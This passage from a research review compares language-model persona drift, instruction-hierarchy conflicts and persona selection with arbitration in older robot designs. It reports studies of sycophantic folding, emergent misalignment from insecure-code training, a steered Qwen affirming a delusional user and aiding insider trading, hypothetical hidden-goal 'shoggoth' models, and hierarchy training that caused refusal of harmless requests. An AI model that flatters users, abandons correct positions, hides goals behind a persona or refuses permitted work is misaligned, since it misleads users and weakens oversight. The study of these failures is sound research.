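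On five questions related to coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Newer models aren't reliably steadier. Among the models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's gap was 1.20, GPT-6's was close to zero, and Claude Fable 5.1's was in between.

The researchers also followed the drift through 57 sessions and found that it was already present at the first measurement, then declined slightly. Coding agents periodically replace part of a long history with a summary, but this did little to restore the default persona. The average change across 169 replacements was −0.03. Most tests gave the model only part of the session, which could have kept the drift from growing, but tests with the full history showed the same pattern.

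The models changed early and then stayed changed, so they were neither dithering nor drifting steadily. Of the older faults, this is closest to carry-over, because the manner of the coding session continued into an unrelated question. Shuffled sessions and sessions about other work had similar effects, so the cause seems to be this kind of text in general. The change was partial, and the models still answered questions about who they were in the usual way.

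However, Claude had written the replies in the main session, so the other models were continuing a conversation they hadn't produced. Some of their drift may be imitation of Claude, much like the substitutes' imitation in *Contagious Fingerprints*. Ding and colleagues haven't tested how far each of the 23 models drifts in a session of its own.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions, but when the researchers tried five judge models, their scores differed even on the direction of the change. Simple counts of features such as hedging phrases showed a shift in the main session, so the evidence that the models' manner changed is stronger than the evidence for how much it changed.

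The researchers also asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this rule more often after the session than after filler. A program that expects only the command could fail as a result, whereas it may not matter much if a coding agent names a favourite language.

### Debates that settle

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations between models end up. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, between either two copies of one model or different models. A program converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, so that similar replies got similar numbers.

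Two copies of the same model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the typical spread of its own endings. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the pattern remained when the researchers removed the instructions to support or oppose the topic.

When different models debated, each usually moved towards its partner's region. GPT-4.1 nano went about 67% of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 27%. Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. Both models also moved a long way in other directions, so the result wasn't simply an average of the two.

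Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system approaches and returns to after a small disturbance. Their debates show that a model reaches similar endings from the same opening, but Ko and Geiping didn't disturb a settled conversation to see whether it would return.

That test would also help with the comparison to older agents. Speakers in a settled debate resemble the Woggles that kept doing something when they should have stopped. If one speaker reported an emergency and the other carried on debating, that would be a case of uninterruptible behaviour, but the settled manner would be harmless if the other dropped the debate at once.

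### Holding a position under pressure

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested what 60 models from 13 companies do when a user pushes them to give up a position. The test has nine scenes, each with four user messages written in advance. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, or encouragement to quit their job and day-trade. Parikh decided beforehand which position the model should keep, and counted a model as folding if it gave up that position in any reply.

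Newer and more capable models held their position more often. The correlation between how often a model gave up its position and its score on a general index of capability was −0.64 in the first three scenes and −0.69 in the other six, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always gave up its position less often. But capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh can't tell which of them matters.

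The main exception was a user who plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an Etsy shop. The models gave in in 83% of these conversations. GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice, but when the user asked it to be happy for them, it said it was and apologised for focusing on the risks. Its tone stayed friendly throughout, so this was a change of policy with little change of persona. Parikh accepts that many readers would find the reply reasonable.

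In the scene with the doctor's note, 94% of the models that folded did so in their first reply, before the user had applied much pressure. These models had never held the position, so their folding involved no change. In the scenes where the user wanted encouragement, most models that folded did so in the third or fourth reply, which looks more like an agent with too little persistence.

However, these scenes can't detect too much persistence. Holding is always the correct response in them, so a model that ignored everything its users said could get a perfect score. Parikh's results therefore can't distinguish a model that weighs objections and rejects bad ones from one that can't be interrupted. A matching set of scenes in which the user turns out to be right would distinguish them.

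Parikh ran each scene twice with every model, and the two runs agreed on whether the model held or folded about 90% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the same model probably held once and folded once in response to identical messages, although some of the disagreement may come from labelling errors. A user would see this as an unexplained change, but the cause could simply be chance, because the models generated each word partly at random.

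### Looking for back-and-forth switching

Parikh's labels can't show whether a model switches back and forth, because a single lapse counts as folding even if the model recovers. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model reversed its position. They told it to defend one side of a debate for five replies, which gave it four chances to change.

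| Model | Average number of changes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 0.01 |

A model that chose its side by tossing a coin before each reply would average two changes. Qwen2.5-7B changed more often than that, so it tended to alternate, which makes it the closest match to dithering in these experiments. A neutral reply also counted as leaving the assigned side, so not every change was a complete reversal.

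The cause may lie in the test itself. After each reply, the simulated user sent the same message, disagreeing with the model's argument without stating a view. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this gives the model no claim to agree with. A model that tries to please the user may therefore change sides, meet the same objection and change back.

This partly resembles the hungry and thirsty agent, because each choice weakens the reason for making it, but here the reversals come from the user's script rather than the agent's own needs. If the user defended a fixed opinion, a model that was only sycophantic should change sides once and stay there. Hong and colleagues also ran scenarios in which the user kept pressing the same view, but they counted reversals only in the debates.

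The arbitration rules predict dithering when two claims are nearly equal, and there is some evidence that something similar happens in language models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on questions where it was certain. An undecided model may also change its answer without any pressure, so a fair test has to include the same conversation without the objection for comparison.

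Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used a measure that can separate alternation from persistence. They recorded whether each reply in a conversation showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request. They then added two probabilities:

P(refuses again after refusing) + P(complies again after complying)

The two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. A higher sum means that the model tends to continue as before, and a lower one means that it tends to alternate. The sum averaged 1.31 across three models in tests of refusal, false answers and agreement with the user. In one set of refusal tests, the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.67. With those values, a model would switch between refusing and complying about 15 times in 100 replies. If it refused just as often overall but each reply were independent, it would switch about 36 times.

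This is evidence against rapid alternation, but the sum can't rule out dithering. The agent described earlier, with a persistence bonus of 5, alternated between eating for three steps and drinking for three steps, and still couldn't meet its needs. If we count only the steps when it eats or drinks, each activity continues two times out of three, so the two rates add up to 1.33. We therefore need to compare the number of switches with how long each task takes.

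Simhi and colleagues also placed similar questions next to each other. A model may refuse two similar requests in a row because both are harmful, even if the first refusal has no influence on the second. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation.

Alternation appears more clearly outside conversation. Ko and Geiping cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The text eventually settled into a cycle of two versions. But only the wording changed, not the persona, and the instruction to paraphrase forces the model to keep changing something.

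No published experiment appears to have tested repeated switching back and forth between personas. Jia and colleagues tested only one switch because several would have made the conversation too long. *When Instructions Change* (2026) comes closer. It simulates conversations in which the user's instructions keep changing, but it measures whether a model obeys the current instructions.

Asking a model to alternate between two personas would show whether carry-over builds up with each switch. It wouldn't test for dithering, because the model would be switching on request. To test for dithering, researchers could give a model two personas equally suited to reply, such as a tutor who only asks questions and an editor who only corrects text. They could then give each persona a task that takes several turns, and count the unrequested switches and the finished tasks.

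## Experiments with conflicting instructions

In many conflicts, one instruction should take priority over the other, though two roles such as tutor and editor may be equally legitimate. If a shop's system prompt forbids discounts and a customer asks for one, the assistant should follow the shop. Developers train models to handle such cases with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions, much as early robots had fixed priorities among their behaviours.

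### A ranking that a model has to learn

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and web pages. They proposed a ranking in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user.

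In Brooks's subsumption architecture, a higher layer's command blocks lower ones whatever they contain, whereas in the instruction hierarchy a lower instruction should lose only if it conflicts with a higher one. For example, Wallace and colleagues say a car salesman bot should agree to speak Spanish but not to become a gardening helper.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this into a formula. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that the source at rank i would accept. Starting from the highest rank:

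Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system prompt requires English and the user asks for three bullet points in French. If the model treats the user's message as a single instruction, no reply can satisfy both the message and the system prompt, and the model may ignore the bullet points along with the French. To keep the bullet points, it has to treat them as a separate instruction.

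This rule allows some compromises that a winner-take-all scheme misses. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between food and a hazard, ranking hazard avoidance first would rule out going south, and the agent would then go west, the best remaining direction for finding food. But the rule never allows a small loss on a high-ranked instruction in return for a large gain on a lower-ranked one.

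Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. For the conflicting ones, they mostly trained the model to reply as if it had never received the lower-ranked instruction. The model's defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests, as we would expect if a fixed ranking leads an agent to neglect its low-ranked goals.

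Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, using programs to check whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. They kept the tasks easy, because a model that can't do a task will fail however well it ranks its instructions. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. But its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%, and its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

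### How well the ranking holds

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) reports results for 32 model configurations, with overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6% of conflicts, and the user's task over instructions in tool output in 69.6%. Without a conflict, they succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, respectively, so inability to do the tasks explains few of the failures.

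Models also followed the ranking more reliably for some instructions than for others. They complied in 93.8% of conflicts when the system prompt limited the topics they could discuss or the opinions they could express, but in only 53.2% when it banned all tool calls. A model can learn to respect the system prompt on one subject and not on another, whereas a robot's wired priorities apply to every command from a given layer.

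A system prompt differs from a user's message in several ways at once, because it comes first, carries the system role and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by sending the same text in different ways to 14 open-weight models. In one task, each instruction required a different format for the field names in the model's reply, such as joining the words with underscores or with hyphens.

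When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63% of such replies. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model usually followed the later one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which had learned the hierarchy in training, mostly followed the operator when they followed either instruction.

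In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed an instruction over a conflicting one more often when it was in a labelled user message than when the same text was in the system role. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar reversal in some models. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of harmless constraints, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Every model obeyed the constraints at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the constraints conflicted, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the best model. Compared with putting both constraints in the user's message, moving one to the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and made little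 difference to the other two.

Many of these models fail to follow the highest-ranked instruction because they haven't reliably learned the ranking. This isn't the usual fault of a fixed ranking. The problem is worse in open-weight models, which averaged 55.5% on conflicts with tool output in McCauley and colleagues' tests, compared with 79.3% for closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on those conflicts.

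### Three stages at which a model can fail

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (June 2026), Kariyappa and Suh studied why models follow the wrong instruction, which a score doesn't show. They divided the process into three stages, in which the model identifies the relevant instructions, resolves any conflict between them, and produces a response that carries out the decision. They then looked for the first stage that went wrong by examining the reasoning that some models write before answering.

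One of their tests used a system prompt that said to respond only in English and a user who later asked for the previous response in French. A model could fail this test at any of the three stages:

| What goes wrong | What the reasoning contains | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It misses an instruction | The user wants French | French |
| It ranks the instructions wrongly | The system prompt requires English, but the user's request is newer and takes priority | French |
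| It ranks them correctly but responds wrongly | The system prompt requires English and outranks the user | French |

The user would see the same French answer in all three cases, but each would need a different fix. The model needs to keep track of the system prompt in the first case, learn the ranking in the second, and act on its own decision in the third.

Gemma-4-31B-IT followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between that prompt and the request for French, but never when there were eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly nearly every time. The model could detect the conflict but didn't apply the ranking when answering the user.

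In their main study, Kariyappa and Suh tested three models with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the conflicting instructions. Failures generally increased with distance, and their causes changed. When the instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on rules such as format and word count came mostly from ranking the instructions wrongly. At longer distances, it increasingly missed the system's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules mostly came at the third stage. In one case, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing a code word, but its answer still contained the word.

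This method depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect everything the model computed. If a model processed an instruction without mentioning it, Kariyappa and Suh would count that instruction as missed. They treat the reasoning as incomplete evidence about the failure.

They also had models check their own drafts against the higher-ranked instructions and revise those drafts where necessary. This cut failures on the format and wording rules by 81% to 99% in the three models they tried, though it made a typical response take 48% longer.

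### Two tasks that compete

In the English and French example, both answers are easy to write. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. The system message and the user's message each give an instruction for processing the other's text. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. To respond correctly, the model must follow the system message and treat the user's instruction as text to process.

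Chen and colleagues combined 99 such instructions into 9,544 conflicts and used short programs to compute the correct answers. Across six models, exact compliance with the system's task before training ranged from 9.7% for Qwen3.6-27B to 55.0% for Nemotron3.5-Lightning.

They also sorted the failures of nine models into Kariyappa and Suh's three stages. Failure to carry out the response was the largest category for eight of them, at 69.1% to 98.2% of the failures analysed. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest compliance score, 9.7%, but none of its analysed failures came from missing an instruction or ranking the two wrongly. It attempted the system's task and made mistakes in the text, so its low score is very weak evidence that it ignores the hierarchy.

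The exception was Gemma4-12B-it, which missed or misunderstood an instruction in 53.9% of the failures analysed, though the analysis covers only answers that matched neither task. Of the 9,544 conflicts, Gemma4-12B-it answered about 4,040 correctly and gave 3,272 answers that matched neither task. In the remaining 2,200 or so, it carried out the user's task perfectly. These make up about two-fifths of all its failures, and most probably come from choosing the wrong task. The same subtraction gives at most about 140 such answers for each of the other four models with both figures available.

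### What training changed

Chen and colleagues then trained two models on these conflicts, using a preferred and a rejected answer for each. The rejected answer always did the user's task perfectly, so the two answers differed in which instruction they followed, not in how well they followed it.

They tested the result on four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict, and divided each model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one. A model that succeeds 80% of the time without a conflict and 60% with one would score 75%. This reduces the influence of general ability, although the score can exceed 100% if a model does better with a conflict.

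Training raised the average score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Adding these conflicts to part of an existing training set raised the score by 18.0 and 10.5 points, compared with training on that part alone. Average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than two points. The models also improved on unfamiliar conflicts, which suggests that they learned something about priority and not only how to process text.

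Another approach is to train a model to reason about the ranking before it answers. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, using 7,192 examples, about half of which contained conflicts. The table gives percentage scores on the conflict portion of IHEval, a benchmark for following the ranking. The middle column shows the untrained model's score when a prompt tells it to think about how the system's and user's instructions relate.

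| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Prompted to consider the ranking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

The three smaller models made most of their gains through training. The largest gained almost 20 points from the prompt alone and only another 1.5 from training, so it could apply the ranking but often didn't until prompted.

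Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without the reasoning step. Its score on conflicts when answering without reasoning rose from 25.1 before training to 45.3 after, slightly below the 46.5 that the untrained model reached with reasoning and the prompt. But its score on compatible instructions fell from 78.8 to 57.0, while the model that learned to reason first scored 89.9.

### Conflict inside the model

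The stages above rely on what a model writes. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) instead looked in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for the decision about which instruction to follow. In one conflict, the system prompt asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Zeng compared such conflicts with ones in which both instructions came from the user but a social cue favoured one of them. For example, a chief executive might want one thing and an intern another, or a majority might disagree with a minority.

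Zeng trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's activations which instruction its reply would obey. The probes' accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off at about layer 10. Even before the model began its reply, then, its activations contained information about which instruction it would follow.

Zeng also measured how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word of the reply. If one raised it and the other lowered it, Zeng counted the conflict as detected. This happened in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user and 16.4% of those between a majority and a minority. The favoured instruction then won about 72% of the time when it came from the majority, but only about 11% of the time when it came from the system. (Zeng's caption gives these last two figures as shares of all prompts, but 72% of all prompts can't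 be detected conflicts if only 16.4% had one.)

The model therefore registered conflicts with the system prompt more often but resolved them in the prompt's favour much less often. Of the three stages, ranking appears to be the weak one, since both instructions influenced the first word. But this is only one small model, and it followed the system prompt least often in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, so it may be an unusually bad example.

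Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted from the model's activations which instruction it would follow, with 97% accuracy. A classifier that used only the type and style of the instructions reached 80%, so the activations contained information beyond those features. The researchers then changed the activations during four kinds of conflict. Using the average of the directions they had found for each kind, they raised compliance with the system instructions from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that separated the two outcomes most accurately raised it to only 15.6%, which shows that a direction can predict the model's decision well but have little effect on it.

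### Complying while objecting

Laddha and colleagues gave models pairs of mutually exclusive instructions. Of the replies that followed one of the two, at most 2.9% mentioned the conflict or hedged, although the models could have pointed out the conflict to the user. Conflicts over values leave more room for compromise.

In August 2026, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested six models on requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into them. One asked for a message to a friend whose father had just died, and added that it should be excessively cheerful and playful. A panel of models classified the responses to 100 such requests:

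| Model | Complied fully | Complied but disavowed it | Refused and offered an alternative | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 6 | 91 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 11 | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 17 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 | 13 | 61 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 30 | 12 | 11 |

A model might disavow its response by including the cheerful message but presenting it as an example of what not to send. This may be a compromise action, since the user gets the text and the model still warns against using it. The hungry and thirsty animal made a similar compromise when it went to the place that had poorer food but also had water.

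But the disavowal could also come from two tendencies interfering with each other, which leaves the user with a message that undermines itself. To decide between these explanations, we would need to score each possible response on both the user's request and the model's values, then check whether the disavowal had the highest total. A gentle message with one funny memory might score higher. Only two of the 600 responses were partial compliance, in which the model provides some of the content and omits or softens the rest.

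In another set of requests, users asked for practical advice and told the model to leave ethics out of it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the advice but objected to that instruction in 17 of 100 cases, and GPT-5 did so in five. The other four models never did. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the ethical concern in its visible reasoning in 83 cases but set it aside every time. The ethical concern and the user's request were both present in the reasoning, but usually only one affected the answer, much as in a winner-take-all scheme.

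The exact counts are less certain for this second set. The panel had a note explaining what each request was testing. When Jalal-Kamali removed the note from a sample, the panel reproduced its original labels less often, especially for requests in this set.

### Arbitration or execution

A model that ranks two instructions wrongly has failed at arbitration, but a model that misses an instruction has failed before arbitration begins. In the flag scheme that O'Reilly describes, a behaviour that never raises its flag can't win, however high its rank. Similarly, a better ranking won't help a model that has lost track of its system prompt, but a reminder can. When Kariyappa and Suh added a general reminder of the hierarchy after the user's message, failures on format and wording rules fell sharply.

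Kariyappa and Suh's third stage contains two different faults. If a model correctly decides to reverse a text but puts some of the letters in the wrong order, it has failed in execution. If it decides to answer in English and then writes French, an inability to write English can't be the cause. This is an arbitration failure, because the losing instruction controlled the answer even though the reasoning contained the right decision. A robot's arbiter determines which commands reach the motors, whereas a language model's reasoning is more text that influences the answer, with no guarantee that the answer will follow it.

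Researchers can tell execution failures from arbitration failures by removing the conflict and giving the model the same task again. If it still fails, the fault is in execution. Most of the failures that McCauley and colleagues and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found were arbitration failures in this broad sense, because the models rarely failed without a conflict. Most of the failures that Chen and colleagues analysed appear to be execution failures, with Gemma4-12B-it the clear exception. Perfect arbitration would barely change the score of a model like Qwen3.6-27B on those tasks, because it was already choosing the right instruction.

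## What selects the persona inside a language model

When a language model follows the wrong instruction, we can call it an arbitration failure without knowing what did the arbitrating. In Brooks's robots, the arbiter was a set of wires between modules, so anyone could trace it. Nobody has a diagram like that for a language model, so researchers change its training or measure its activations to find out whether it contains rival personas and something that chooses between them.

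### One set of weights

A model's personas differ only in their activations. They all come from the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during a conversation. This is the main difference between personas and a robot's behaviours. The lower layers of Brooks's robots could work without the higher ones, but nobody can remove the pirate persona from a language model, because the weights that produce it also produce the lawyer and the default Assistant.

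*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that personas may share most of their machinery, with a few directions in the model's activations adjusting how it works. The paper describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. For the default Assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the reading for phishing became high, so both characters apparently used the same mechanism with different settings. Attila's hormones also adjusted many behaviours at once, but Brooks's group had written those behaviours separately.

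We should expect different faults in a language model than in a robot built from separate modules. A builder can rewrite the robot's door module without changing its obstacle module, but training that alters one persona may alter others. The robot's arbiter can also choose badly even when every module works. In a language model, the same machinery may produce the personas and choose between them, so damage to it could affect both functions.

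### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026. According to this theory, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a language model learned to imitate in pretraining, and the traits of this character, the Assistant, explain most of the behaviour users see. Ko and Geiping cite a related argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that developers never fully defined this character, so the language model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

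The theory is mainly about selection during training, whereas a robot's arbiter selects from moment to moment. To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give the reply in it. Training on that example should make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code also produced text about wanting to harm people. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if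 it were still the nineteenth century.

The Assistant also has traits that developers had no obvious reason to teach it. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", presumably because most of the characters it learned from were human.

One objection is that these explanations came after the results. If the training had produced a careless but friendly Assistant, the theory could have explained that too, since most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. Defenders can reply that the training examples added flaws nobody had asked for, which looks worse than carelessness. The bird-name result is also less open to this objection, since few modern writers use the old names. Even so, predictions made before an experiment would be much better evidence.

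The theory may also not last, because longer reinforcement learning could gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues accept that the theory may become less useful as post-training grows, though they hadn't seen this happen during 2025.

### Is there anything behind the persona?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an assistant does, and they discuss several alternatives. One is the operating-system view, in which the model is a neutral engine that runs characters, and any goals belong to the characters. To illustrate this view, they imagine "persona submodules" that contain the logic for simulating characters, but no one has found such submodules in a model.

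The shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at the other extreme. On this view, the model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. There could also be a second human-like character who plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. Or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful Assistant eventually goes wrong without intending to.

In the router view, which comes closest to an arbiter, post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled although neither character lies, and even a thorough study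 of Alice's character would not reveal the cause.

Marks and colleagues tested what models write outside the Assistant's part of a conversation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might. This is some evidence against the idea that the model contains a hidden agent that pursues its own goals whatever the model is writing.

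But the Assistant's preferences evidently influence some text in which another character is speaking. In another test, a user promised to toss a coin and have the model solve a problem about dice if it landed heads, or help to poison a city's water if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, which stopped just before the result. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant therefore differs from a robot's feeding module, which has no effect while it is switched off.

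Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle which view is right. The coin toss result could reflect goals in the model itself, a general leakage of the Assistant's traits, or a tendency to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of their 275 roles, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that didn't adopt the role and averaged the activations over the rest. This average represents each role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

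They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

v = (average for the default Assistant) − (average for the roles that the model fully adopted)

If h is the model's activations during a new reply, the reply's position on the axis is h·v divided by the length of v. A high value means the model is close to its default Assistant persona.

They also searched for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which role was the Assistant. This direction was close to the axis. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from one end, near roles such as consultant and reviewer, with ghosts and bards at the other end. The roles were in much the same order in all three models.

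A direction can predict a model's choice well and still have little effect on it, so Lu and colleagues tested the axis's effect by pushing the activations along it. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. The axis therefore helps to control whether a model keeps its identity as an AI.

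Part of this axis also existed before post-training. Pushing base models towards the Assistant, along the axis found in post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. This fits the theory that post-training refined helpful characters that the models could already imitate.

None of this shows that the personas are separate parts, since a model can be at any point along the axis, and four to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Beckmann and Butlin propose that the space still contains a few stable regions, which models tend to enter and don't easily leave. Their candidates are the helpful Assistant, an evil persona, and "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious. They treat most other roles as shallow, and cite an experiment in which an Assistant playing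 Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort didn't. If they are right, a model changing regions would resemble a robot switching behaviours more closely than a model changing roles would. But nobody has yet mapped the boundaries between these regions.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then measured how the models moved along the axis during conversations. Other models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and each conversation had up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to change their persona.

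Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model close to its Assistant persona. It moved away from that persona when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed it to describe its own experience. In one conversation, Qwen eventually told a user with delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Ding and colleagues found that the model's manner changed after much longer coding sessions. This is consistent with the coding results, because they judged the text of the replies, and a model can change its style without moving far along this axis.

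Distance from the Assistant is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the new persona. In another test on Qwen, the further a reply was from the Assistant, the more likely a harmful answer was to follow, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

These experiments used simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time. Lu and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning, so they didn't test whether thinking before each reply would have kept it closer to the Assistant.

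### A selector with little persistence?

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning, then used these numbers to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message predicted the position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

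They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, whatever selects the persona has little persistence, like the hungry and thirsty agent without a persistence bonus.

However, each message depends on the conversation so far. A user who has confided in a model for ten turns will probably do so again in the eleventh. The latest message therefore contains information about the earlier ones, and those earlier messages may be what shifted the model's persona.

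We can test the conclusion with a simple imaginary selector. Let mₜ be the pull of the user's message at turn t, and pₜ the model's position:

pₜ = k·pₜ₋₁ + mₜ

Here k is the share of the old position that carries over to the next turn. Suppose that the pulls of neighbouring messages have a correlation of r, which falls to r² for messages two turns apart, and so on. If we also add some random noise to each measurement of the position, very different selectors give the same results:

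| Share carried over (k) | Correlation between neighbouring messages (r) | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The last selector keeps three-quarters of its old position at every turn, but it has the same two R² values as a selector that keeps none. The two otherwise differ only in the amount of noise and how closely users stick to their subject. Each of Lu and colleagues' conversations was about one subject, so a high correlation between messages is plausible. Their figures are consistent with a selector that has little persistence, but don't demonstrate it.

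These results make it unlikely that each message pushes the model a certain distance and the pushes simply add up. If that were the case, the message should have predicted the change well.

A better test would send the same message after different conversations. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes close. After Qwen had taken on the persona of a broker who helps with insider trading, the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, and the model gradually returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier. If only the latest message mattered, the how-to questions should have made no difference. But this is one conversation, and the passport question itself may explain some of the change.

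### What carries a persona forward

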